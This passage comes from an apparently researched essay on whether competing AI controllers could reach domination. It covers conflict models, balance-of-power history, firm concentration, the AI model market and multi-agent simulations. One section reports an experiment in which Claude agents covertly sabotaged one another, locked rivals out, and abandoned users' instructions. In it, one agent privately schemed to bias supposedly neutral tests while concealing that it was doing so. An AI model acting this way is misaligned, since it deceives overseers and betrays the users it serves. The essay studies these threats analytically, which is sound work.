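Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack in most cases unless failure carries a substantial penalty. The penalty might be retaliation or the loss of trade, so a leader that bought essential parts from its rivals would lose more by attacking. They also suggest building AIs with bounded utility functions, which limit how much more an AI can value total victory than a comfortable peace. The follower should nearly always prepare a defence, because doing so is a small burden compared with being permanently disabled.

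A follower could attack instead, but it would beat a leader preparing a defence only if the attack time plus the lag were shorter than the defence time. The leader might well attack first, too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think the result changes little if either side can attack or defend.

Doubt about who is ahead matters more. In the case with an average lag of 60, an agent that knows it leads is almost certain to win, while one that is behind has almost no chance. An agent that gives itself a 50% chance of being ahead therefore has about a 50% chance of winning. Those odds still justify an attack if failure would do it little harm, but not if failure would bring severe retaliation. The agent also has more reason to defend itself, since another agent may already be preparing to attack.

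With more agents, the leader has to beat every rival to become the only one left. If it has a 90% chance against each and the results are independent, its chance of beating them all is 35% with ten rivals and about 0.6% with 49. It may also have to divide its resources among the attacks, which makes each one slower.

The results wouldn't be independent if the rivals all ran the same software. If one flaw gave access to all 49, a leader with a 90% chance of exploiting it would have a 90% chance of beating everyone. The model also counts defeating 30 of the 49 rivals as a failure, although the leader could use the captured computers to attack the other 19.

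### Why a deal might fail

Fighting destroys resources that the two sides could have shared, so both should prefer some settlement. Suppose a leader has a 60% chance of winning a war over 100 units, and the war would destroy 20 of them. The leader can expect 48 units from fighting and the follower 32, so both would do better with a peaceful split of 60 to 40.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite two reasons from the political scientist James Fearon why rational parties might fight anyway, one of which is private information. A follower with a hidden weakness has reason to bluff, and a leader that knows this may disbelieve even an honest warning. Uncertainty about rivals' strength can therefore cause wars when agents can bargain, although it favours plurality in the basic model, where they can't.

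Fearon's other reason is that neither side may be able to commit to keeping the deal. If the leader's chance of winning will be 90% next year, it will then expect 72 units from a war and won't accept less. The follower could keep at most 28 units, which is less than the 32 it can expect from fighting now. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that any concession the follower makes strengthens the leader and makes a later attack more attractive. Fast growth in AI capability would make this problem worse, because the balance of power could change completely soon after a deal.

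Patience can also lead to war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that a fight may change the two sides' positions far into the future, so a party that cares about the future may reject a settlement that is better in the short run. For example, two equal controllers might each produce 50 units a year and spend 30 on arms, leaving 20. A war would destroy this year's output and permanently halve what the economy can produce. But the winner would then have 50 units a year and no rival to arm against, so each side, with an even chance of winning, could expect an average of 25 units a year from next year on. A controller patient enough to have a discount factor above 0.8 would fight. The patient agents that accumulate capital most successfully in peacetime could therefore be the most willing to start a war.

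These arguments are weaker if AIs can make binding promises, or merge by agreement as Dai suggests. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that a leader with much to gain from trade might keep its word, which would favour plurality.

### Combining against the leader

A leader too strong for any single rival may still be weaker than several rivals together. In multiplayer strategy games, players often ally against whoever gets ahead because they can see that they will lose otherwise. Competing AIs could do the same. If an AI's growth eventually slows as it gets larger, shifting alliances might keep any one AI from winning for a very long time.

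Suppose a leader has 40% of all resources, its three rivals have 20% each, and each party commits everything to a fight that only one side can win. Extending the formula to several parties gives these chances for the leader:

| Leader's opponents | m = 0.5 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One rival alone | 59% | 80% |
| All three, each fighting for itself | 32% | 57% |
| All three, united | 45% | 31% |

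When force is decisive, the leader's chance of winning falls from 57% to 31% if its rivals unite. When m is 0.5, their uniting helps the leader, because small forces achieve more separately than together. Rivals also need a coalition less in that case, since repeated rounds of fighting tend to even out the shares.

The share of resources at which a leader becomes safe from its rivals depends on how well they coordinate and how much of an advantage defenders have. A coalition that uses its full strength can match a leader with 50% of all resources. If poor coordination wastes half its strength, it can match a leader with at most 33%. If a fully effective coalition is defending, and defending doubles its force, the limit would rise to 67%.

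The rivals must also be willing to contribute. Suppose each of the three can give up 5 units to help contain the leader, and every contribution is worth 3 units to each of them. A contribution produces 9 units of benefit in total, but the contributor gives up 5 and gets back only 3, so each would rather leave the job to the other two. With 49 small rivals instead of three large ones, each would get an even smaller share of the benefit.

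The leader can make this worse by offering one rival cheap chips to stay neutral and offering another a share of the gains. Its rivals may also disagree about who the threat is. If two controllers are growing fast, weakening one helps the other.

Free riding doesn't always help the leader, though. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) adds it to Hirshleifer's model by treating each side as a group whose members would rather leave the fighting to others. A mixture of fighting and production can then be stable even when m is above 1. This result depends on free riding within each side. A controller whose copies all share its aims would fight at full strength, as Hirshleifer assumed, while a coalition of separate controllers would not.

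### The record of state systems

International relations scholars have debated for decades whether states reliably unite against a potential conqueror. The usual evidence comes from modern Europe, where no state managed to conquer the rest. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) and a companion book by the same group, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), look further back. The book's eight case studies cover premodern and non-European systems, including the ancient Middle East under Assyria, China's Warring States, ancient India and the Mediterranean during the rise of Rome. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth report that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

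Kaufman and colleagues draw on several explanations for why balancing fails. States far from the rising power left the balancing to its neighbours, and some neighbours submitted in the hope of mild treatment. Others joined the stronger side for a share of the gains. States could also copy a rising power's army or administration, but people who benefited from the old arrangements often resisted. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009) reviews four books on the subject and concludes that together they are strong evidence against the idea that balance is the natural condition of international politics.

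Hegemony is much weaker than domination, however. Kaufman and colleagues define it as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and they classify a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it. Even Rome had powerful neighbours outside its control, including the Parthian Empire. The Assyrian and Roman empires also eventually fell, so neither position was irreversible. The record is good evidence that coalitions often fail to stop a leader, but poor evidence that the leader's victory is permanent.

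Some limits on ancient empires might not apply to AI controllers. Conquered people often rebelled, and rulers couldn't govern territory that their messengers took months to reach. Kaufman and colleagues expect one state to win more easily when it can turn conquests into further power. A captured data centre could run the victor's agents almost immediately, and they would have no loyalty to the previous owner. But the previous owner might destroy or lock the chips first, which would make conquest less rewarding.

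Other differences make a balance of power more likely. States next to a rising power had the most reason to resist it. An agent that attacks over the internet can reach every rival, so fewer of them could feel safe enough to stay out of a coalition against it. New powers from the edges, such as Russia and the United States, also repeatedly saved the European balance. New AI companies might do the same, provided they could still obtain chips.

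How a leader behaves also affects whether others unite against it. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that over the past five centuries coalitions often formed against a leading state in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. Sea powers cared more about access to markets than about taking other great powers' territory. As power at sea became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and other states more often allied with the leader than against it. An AI controller that sold useful services and seized nothing might also gain allies until it was too strong to stop.

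### Three Claude agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's experiment with copies that sabotaged one another also shows how such conflicts can end. Each of the three copies had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None initially knew about the others, and only one could fully succeed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

Agents running on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sometimes disguised their sabotage. Anthropic sorted the endings into four types:

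- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one gave up.
- Truce: all of them agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- No settlement: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or not at all. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their sabotage and asked a human to decide.

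But the 98% figure leaves out some of the fighting. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent had already won by force before it restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily more cooperative and can take forceful action faster. The losing agents in these episodes regained access because the winner chose to let them back in, and a winner with different aims might not have done so.

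The conflict was also easy to settle because the agents were copies of one model, owned nothing, and lost nothing lasting by leaving a rewrite unfinished. Controllers competing for chips and energy would have much more to lose by stopping, and they might have no human judge whom they all accepted.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test the three versions of the program and keep the one that performed best. The agent writing in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to appear to be doing this. After losing, the other two agents gave up their versions and abandoned their users' instructions. They kept a promise after it had turned out badly for them, which Fearon's argument suggests is difficult. There was still a single winner, and it had helped to choose the rules of the contest.

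## What firms and the market for AI models show

Firms have competed for customers, workers and capital for centuries, and the law has mostly kept them from taking one another's property by force. This makes them the closest existing match for the market Miller and Drexler imagined for AI programs. Some firms have grown enormous, but none has taken over a modern economy. Companies that develop AI models are a newer test, and they already compete for the compute, capital and energy that AI agents would need.

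### How luck makes some firms large

In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size. If Gibrat's law holds, a firm with ten employees is as likely to grow by 20% next year as one with ten thousand. This is the earlier growth equation with β at zero, plus luck. A firm's size S after t years is then

log Sₜ = log S₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ

where each ε is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Good and bad years partly cancel, but the spread of log sizes still grows as σ√t. Suppose a very large number of firms start out identical, σ is 0.2, and no firm opens or closes:

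| Years | Share of the total belonging to the largest 1% of firms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 25 | 9% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 400 | 95% |

Real firm sizes don't spread out indefinitely, because failing firms close and new ones start small. With steady entry, Gibrat's law can produce a settled distribution in which the number of firms larger than s is proportional to 1/s^α. In *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes* (2001), Robert Axtell found an α of about 1.06 in census data on millions of American firms. When α is close to 1, firms with at least 1,000 employees are about a tenth as common as firms with at least 100.

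A few very large AI controllers among many small ones would therefore be weak evidence of superior ability or increasing returns. Even in a highly unequal distribution, the largest member can be far from dominant. Walmart, the largest private employer in the United States, employs about 1.6 million Americans, or 1% of the country's workers.

Gibrat's law is only roughly right. Small firms that survive tend to grow faster than large ones, and their growth is more erratic. *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies* (Stanley et al., 1996) reported that the volatility of growth falls roughly as size to the power −0.15. A company 1,000 times as large as another would have growth about a third as volatile. If the large company were 1,000 independent businesses, its growth would be only about a thirtieth as volatile, so some shocks must hit many parts of a large company at once.

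### A century of rising concentration

The largest American corporations have held a growing share of corporate assets over the past hundred years. Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann documented this with tax statistics in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, published in 2024. The largest 1% held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% by the late 2010s. The share of the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. Industries that invested more in research and information technology became more concentrated, and output grew faster in industries where concentration rose more. That fits growing economies of scale better than it fits monopolists restricting supply.

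But the United States has roughly six million corporations, so the largest 0.1% are several thousand companies. Together they can own nearly everything without any one of them owning a large share.

In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor and four colleagues found that concentration rose between 1982 and 2012 in all six sectors they examined. In the average manufacturing industry, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from 38% to 43%. They attribute this to customers becoming better at finding the best offer, through online price comparison for example, which moved sales towards the most productive firms. AI agents that compare every supplier before buying could strengthen this effect.

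Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found that in many industries, market concentration had fallen locally while it rose nationally. When a national chain opens a shop in a new town, its share of the national market grows, but the town also gains another competitor.

### Why some markets have few firms

Economies of scale are the simplest cause of concentration. Suppose a product costs $10 billion to develop, no matter how many people buy it. A firm with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while a rival with 10 million has to recover $1,000.

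A product has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each customer as others join. Suppose one telephone company has 60 subscribers, another has 40, and their lines don't connect. A newcomer who joins the larger network can call 60 people, so most newcomers will choose it and its lead will grow. If the companies connect their lines, a newcomer can call 100 people from either network, and the larger company loses this advantage.

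Neither cause fully explains why a market that has grown a hundredfold may still have only a handful of firms. John Sutton addressed this in his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*. In a standard model, n equal firms share total sales of S, and each earns S/n² before paying a fixed cost F. Firms enter until those earnings only just cover the fixed cost, so

n = √(S/F)

If sales are $100 million and the fixed cost is $1 million, the market has room for ten firms. If sales grow to $10 billion and the fixed cost stays the same, it has room for 100.

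Sutton argued that the fixed cost often grows with the market. If customers will switch to a better product, and firms can improve their products by spending more on research or advertising, a bigger market justifies more spending. If the fixed cost is always a sixteenth of total sales, there is room for four firms however large the market becomes. Sutton compared food and drink industries in six countries and found that those with heavy advertising stayed concentrated even where the market was large.

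AI models seem to be this kind of product. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Companies' spending on using AI has recently grown even faster, from $33 billion to an annual rate of $177 billion in a year, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). If developers keep raising their budgets to match, there may be room for only a few of them at the frontier, even as the market grows.

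### How leaders lose their place

A large firm can still lose market share. When a merger created US Steel in 1901, the company made about two thirds of American steel, but its rivals expanded faster, and ten years later its share had fallen to about half.

New technology gives newcomers a chance to displace a monopolist. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already has. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year, and a new technology would raise this to $12 billion. Developing it is worth $2 billion a year to the monopolist, but $12 billion to a newcomer that could take over the whole market.

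Richard Gilbert and David Newbery answered in 1982 that a monopolist also has more to lose. Suppose that if a newcomer entered the market, it would earn $5 billion a year and the monopolist would earn $4 billion. If the monopolist bought the newcomer instead, it would earn $12 billion, so it could pay up to $8 billion a year for a business worth $5 billion to its owners. This suggests that outsiders will unseat leaders mainly when the leaders underestimate them, the law blocks a sale, or the outsiders refuse to sell.

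Economists disagree about how long market leaders usually last. Alfred Chandler emphasised companies that stayed on top for decades, while Joseph Schumpeter emphasised "creative destruction", in which new firms displace established ones. In *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* (2007), Sutton followed 45 Japanese manufacturing industries for 23 years. He argued that we can call a leader's tenure long or short only by comparing it with what chance would produce.

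Suppose a leader has 30% of a market and its nearest rival has 20%, and the gap changes at random, typically by two points over a year. Even with no lasting advantage, the leader has about a 70% chance of staying ahead for 23 years. If it starts only two points ahead, the chance is about 17%. Staying ahead for a long time is therefore good evidence of a lasting advantage only if the leader started with a narrow lead, or if shares in its industry usually change quickly.

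### Why no firm has absorbed an economy

Coase argued that firms become more costly to organise as they grow. This is one reason no firm has taken over the whole economy, but several others have little to do with efficiency. Employees take what they know and start rivals, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Owners spend their profits, and their heirs divide what remains. A firm that dominates one industry usually knows little about the next, and its customers spend most of their money elsewhere. Standard Oil once refined about 90% of American oil but never came close to owning the American economy.

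States have also intervened against powerful firms. The US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911. The East India Company came closer than most firms to ruling an economy. It had its own army and controlled much of India. But the British state had granted its trading monopoly, and in 1858 the state took over its territory.

| Limit on firms | What it depends on | Whether it would hold for an AI controller |
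|---|---|---|
| Large organisations are hard to manage | Partly human limits | Less, if copies coordinate well |
| Employees leave and start rivals | Human ambition, and laws that let them go | Less, while copies stay loyal |
| Owners spend, die and divide their estates | Human lives and wants | Not for an AI that reinvests everything |
| Skill in one industry doesn't carry over | Partly human limits | Less, for a general agent |
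| States protect property and block mergers | Law | Only while states can enforce it |
| Customers want a second supplier | Neither | Yes, while customers stay independent |

So the history of firms is only moderately reassuring. Many firms have continued to coexist under limits that AI could weaken, and the legal limits would last only if the law survived a very powerful controller's efforts to change it.

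### Who leads the market for AI models

Menlo Ventures estimates how much companies spend on models through APIs, the connections that let one program use another:

| Developer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| Others | 12% | 5% |
| Concentration index | about 2,800 | about 4,100 |

American regulators treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its report draws on a survey of nearly 400 American executives, so the exact shares are uncertain. But even a large error would leave two companies with most of the money. Their positions are also recent. Menlo's previous report put OpenAI at 50% in 2023 and Anthropic at 12%.

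Anthropic's lead looks smaller when measured by number of customers. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, used payment records from the finance company Ramp and found that 44.8% of its business customers paid Anthropic in October and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Since only 56.8% paid for any AI, at least 28.6% must have paid both companies, which is at least half of those that paid for AI.

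In one survey, 162 companies named the main platform on which they build agents (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Of these, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and only 11% Anthropic. A company may therefore build its agents with one developer's tools and run them on another's model.

Rankings by capability change faster than rankings by sales. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. The June scores come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), and the later ones from Artificial Analysis's own announcements. Artificial Analysis changed the tests during this period, so scores in different rows aren't comparable.

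| Date in 2026 | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June | Claude Opus 4.8 (61.4) | GPT-5.5 (60.2) |
| 9 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied | |
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | GPT-6 Astra (57) |
| 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra (about 62) |

The top model was different on each date, but Anthropic's models were first or tied for first every time, with OpenAI's close behind. This is a little like the yeast and *E. coli* populations in which new mutants kept replacing old ones within a surviving lineage.

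Developers behind the leader can still catch up quickly. Google's best model scored 50 on the Intelligence Index in late October, eight points behind the leader. Three weeks later, a new Google model had reached 60, ahead of October's leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The leader also depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the latest version of its index, models from five developers each led at least one of its nine tests. On a different index, GPT-6 Astra narrowly beat Claude Fable 5.1 overall but lost to it on software (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design and finance. These differences could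 support more than one developer, as different diets supported more than one species of *Paramecium* in Gause's experiments, but only if customers care enough about the differences to keep buying from several developers.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them, but most leading developers keep their best models closed. The capability gap between open and closed models is a rough measure of lead time, and of how much capability a controller could have without any leading developer's permission.

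In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

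Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best open-weight model on 3 December. By then it was 93 days behind, including the 29 days since its release, during which no better open-weight model came out. Epoch AI gives a similar figure, an average lag of four months since January 2026.

Open models trail by more on harder or less familiar tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes a trailing model look closer to the leader than it is. When Artificial Analysis moved to an index based mostly on private questions or answers, the best open-weight model went from three points behind the leader to 12. Some of this change may be because the new index tests different skills.

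Use of open-weight models is growing much faster than spending on them. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, open-weight models processed 78% of all tokens in late November, up from 31% a year earlier. Yet closed models still receive nearly three quarters of the spending, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Those figures imply that customers pay roughly ten times as much per token for closed models. Revenue matters more for buying chips, but token share may better indicate whose models run the world's agents.

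The open-weight market is also concentrated. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news report on Menlo's survey, gives Kimi 61% of American companies' spending on open-weight models, DeepSeek 15% and the Chinese GLM models 11%. Those shares give a concentration index of about 4,100, the same as for the API market as a whole. But many companies can host the same open-weight model and compete on price, so Kimi's large share doesn't give its developer, Moonshot, the control over users that Anthropic has over Claude customers.

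### What keeps followers close

Developers can charge a high price for a new capability only briefly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. At 66% a quarter, a task that costs $10 when only the leading model can do it would cost $3.40 three months later, about when the best open-weight model catches up.

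*The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in prices at only five- to tenfold a year. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article asked how much of the fall came from developers selling at a loss with investors' money. If much of it did, prices could rise again once weaker rivals ran out of funding.

Price cuts can come from the leader as well as from followers. In Roodman and Bye's most striking example, the cost of answering hard science questions fell 725-fold in under 18 months, and both models in the comparison came from OpenAI. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, which matched the company's two-month-old GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost. Tabarrok (2026) concludes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are a smaller threat than they appear, because the leading developers' models are getting cheaper too. A leader that sells both the best model and a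 cheap one leaves followers little room to compete, as in the earlier case of a controller that runs the best model of each kind.

Followers also learn directly from the leader's models through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on answers from a stronger "teacher". A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that the practice had spread from universities to industry. In one 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. A developer with few chips can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it indefinitely.

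Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said engineering, algorithms and data mattered as much. Distillation can't transfer all of a model's abilities, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A developer that only distills can get closer to the leader but is unlikely to overtake it.

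### What could widen the gap

Distillation and price competition both depend on the leader selling access to its best models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier, with unreleased models. If the leader used each new model privately for two months before selling it, Kimi's 64-day lag would be about four months. But followers have unreleased models too. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights.

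Even a constant lead time would become a bigger advantage if capability started doubling faster.

The need for compute and capital favours the largest developers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front. Anthropic's computing costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Those costs are growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese developers can buy, however much money they have.

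Customers can also improve the product they buy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could train directly on feedback from their users, which would be much harder for a developer whose model runs on other people's computers. More users would then produce a better model, which would attract more users. The market has had few such network effects so far, because a company gains little from using the same model as another company.

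In *Concentrating Intelligence*, first published in 2024, Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra found fierce competition among leading AI developers. They thought concentration could increase, because training has large fixed costs and one general model can serve many uses. They were also concerned that the market could tip towards a single developer, and that developers could join up with suppliers of computing or with the businesses that build on their models.

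AI model developers are already moving into their customers' businesses. According to Menlo, sales of the leading developers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Other companies' sales of AI coding tools grew 2.9-fold, to $10 billion, but their share of the market fell from about 78% to 29%.

Still, the leaders' growth may be slowing. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, equivalent to a steady 21% a month. In October, Ramp's customers increased their spending on Anthropic's models by only 0.5% and on OpenAI's by 2.1%. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised its share of paying customers from 4.1% to 6.3% in the same month, and Kharazian expects it to turn a two-way race into a three-way one. One month of data from one payments company is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a well-funded entrant challenging leaders who recently looked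 secure.

### Who the agents work for

A developer with 55% of the market doesn't hold 55% of the resources that its customers' agents control. Companies' total spending on AI is less than 0.2% of world output, so even a monopoly of this market would fall far short of domination. How developers and customers split the gains from using AI matters more.

Open-weight models affect that split even when few customers choose them. Suppose the leading model does work worth $100 to a customer, and an open-weight model three months behind does work worth $80 at a price of $1. The customer would gain $79 from using the open model, so the leader can charge at most $21. Without the open model, or another close rival, the leader could charge almost $100. A wider gap between the leader and its followers would therefore move wealth from the controllers who use AI to the developer who sells it.

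Spending on AI is unequal among customers too. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. A typical firm in the top 1% of spenders pays $10,200 per employee per month for AI, while the median firm pays about $16. If agents become a major source of wealth, the firms that can afford the most of them may grow richer faster than the rest, even in a market with many competing developers.

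Personal agents could give developers more influence over the people who use them. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) summarises a 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. All the major AI companies have launched such agents since mid-2026, and each wants people to use its agent to shop, travel, read the news and deal with the government. Colville fears that companies with existing monopolies will extend them to agents. For example, Google's assistant draws on or benefits from up to 29 other Google products, from Gmail to Android, and users whose agent depends on these products would find it hard to leave. A company in that position could charge merchants for access to its users or steer purchases towards its partners.

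Google's fall from 21% to 9% of API spending shows that owning popular products doesn't guarantee success with AI. But the institute's concern may still be justified for consumers, because people whose email, calendar and payments all come from one company can't switch as easily as businesses that buy models through an API.

Ramesh Raskar of MIT expects a much more dispersed future. In MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, he compares today's AI to the mainframe era and predicts a shift like the one to personal computers, with five or ten agents for each person and others for every company, city and fridge. The comparison also weakens his case, because Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers around 2000. Microsoft could decide what software came with the machines that hundreds of millions of people owned.

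Agents could also make the markets they buy from more concentrated. *The economics of agents* (Cowen, 2026) quotes Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, asking whether well-informed agents will all settle on the same product or find a different one to suit each person's taste. If they all choose the same product, its seller could dominate the market even if every buyer's agent is independent and has a different owner.

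## Experiments with competing language-model agents

People still run the companies that sell AI models and most of the companies that buy them. Since 2023, researchers have put language models in charge of simulated shops, freelance businesses and households, and recorded how the money ended up divided among them. In Qian's betting market, the best-informed Claude agent always ended up with nearly all the money. Most other experiments ended with several competitors, but their rules often made a single winner impossible or very slow to emerge.

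### Unequal profits without a monopoly

*Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) put 20 models in charge of competing retailers. Each retailer started with 22,500 units of money. In each of six steps, the retailers bid at auction for 1,000 items, then set prices and wrote an advertising slogan. Slogans affected which retailers a customer noticed, and the customer bought from the cheapest of those that had the item. Zheng and colleagues ran the market ten times.

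Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of 36,589 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made 26,104. Together they earned more than half of all profit, while 14 of the 20 models made less than 3,500 each. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one party has everything, rose from 0.07 to 0.21 during a run. The top four retailers' share rose from 23% to 33%. Yet the concentration index stayed between about 800 and 1,000, far below the regulators' threshold of 1,800.

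Both can be true because profits were much more unequal than holdings. Adding each model's average profit to its starting money raises Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of the total from 5% to about 10%. A retailer with a 10% share adds only 100 points to the index. The index for all 20 retailers' holdings is about 550, compared with 500 if they all held the same amount. The published index is too high to have been calculated from the same shares as the top-four figure, so it probably measures something else, such as sales.

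If the market ran for longer with the same division of profits, each retailer's share of all money would approach its share of profits. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share would rise towards 31%, and the index towards about 1,700. The leader might do even better, because a retailer with more money can buy more stock. A retailer's starting money could buy at most 7.5% of the items in a step, by value, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's final holdings could buy about a fifth. Zheng and colleagues found that early success paid for later bids, while retailers that won no stock had no sales to pay for the next auction. By the end, only about 40% of the retailers were active.

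The retailers didn't protect themselves by finding niches. Zheng and colleagues created four groups of customers, who cared about low prices, ethics, fashion or quality. The retailers' slogans varied at first but soon became very similar, which the researchers attribute to imitation. A retailer may have had little to gain from a niche, though, since the match between slogans and customers was only weakly related to profit.

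Niches mattered more in a simulated freelance market. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a simulation in which eight language models and two simple fixed programs competed for work over 100 rounds. In each round, an agent could either bid for jobs or train. Clients preferred low prices and good reputations. Over ten runs, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 15.0% of the market and GPT-5 14.2%. The ten agents' shares give a concentration index of about 1,160, compared with 1,000 for ten equal shares.

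No agent could have had a much larger share, because the platform let each agent take at most three of the 16 jobs it listed each round, or 19%.

Chiu and colleagues also varied this limit, using 100 agents that acted at random. When agents could do many jobs at once, those with the best reputations took a disproportionate number of them. If there was also only one type of job, a single agent could dominate the market. Having more types of job reduced inequality because agents had a separate reputation for each type. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.70 with one type to 0.24 with 64. Chiu and colleagues compare the single-winner result with Zhao and colleagues' *CompeteAI* (2023), in which GPT-4 agents ran rival restaurants and early advantages reinforced themselves.

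An AI agent that can copy itself can do an almost unlimited number of jobs, so the single-winner result may be a better guide to a real AI economy than the 15% shares. A controller with enough copies could also build a reputation in all 64 types of work, so the variety of work might protect its rivals less than it did in the simulation.

### Whether early wealth lasts

Most of these experiments are too short to test whether an early lead lasts. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes one that ran for up to 26 simulated weeks. Its 100 agents worked shifts and bought food in a model of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, and some owned businesses.

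Regmi and colleagues ranked the agents by wealth at the start and end of each run and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that no agent changed rank.

| Simulated weeks | Runs | Rank correlation | Share of wealth held by the richest ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.964 | 58% |
| 12 | 4 | 0.832 | 54% |
| 26 | 1 | 0.752 | 51% |

Over periods longer than two weeks, agents changed places and wealth became slightly more equal. A researcher who stopped after two weeks would have concluded that the order was fixed. Only one run lasted 26 weeks, so the results in the last row could be unusual.

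The town is also weak evidence about competition, because its agents hardly competed. When tourist arrivals rose twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, but wages barely changed. Owners could change their prices at any time but did so only about 18 times in a run of 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still had 97% of the money at the end of the two-week run. Agents that neither spend nor invest can't compound an advantage. A rival that cut prices, hired the best workers and reinvested its profits might have done very well against them.

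The results also depended heavily on the model. Replacing Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b increased the number of agents that moved between fifths of the wealth ranking by 62%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect.

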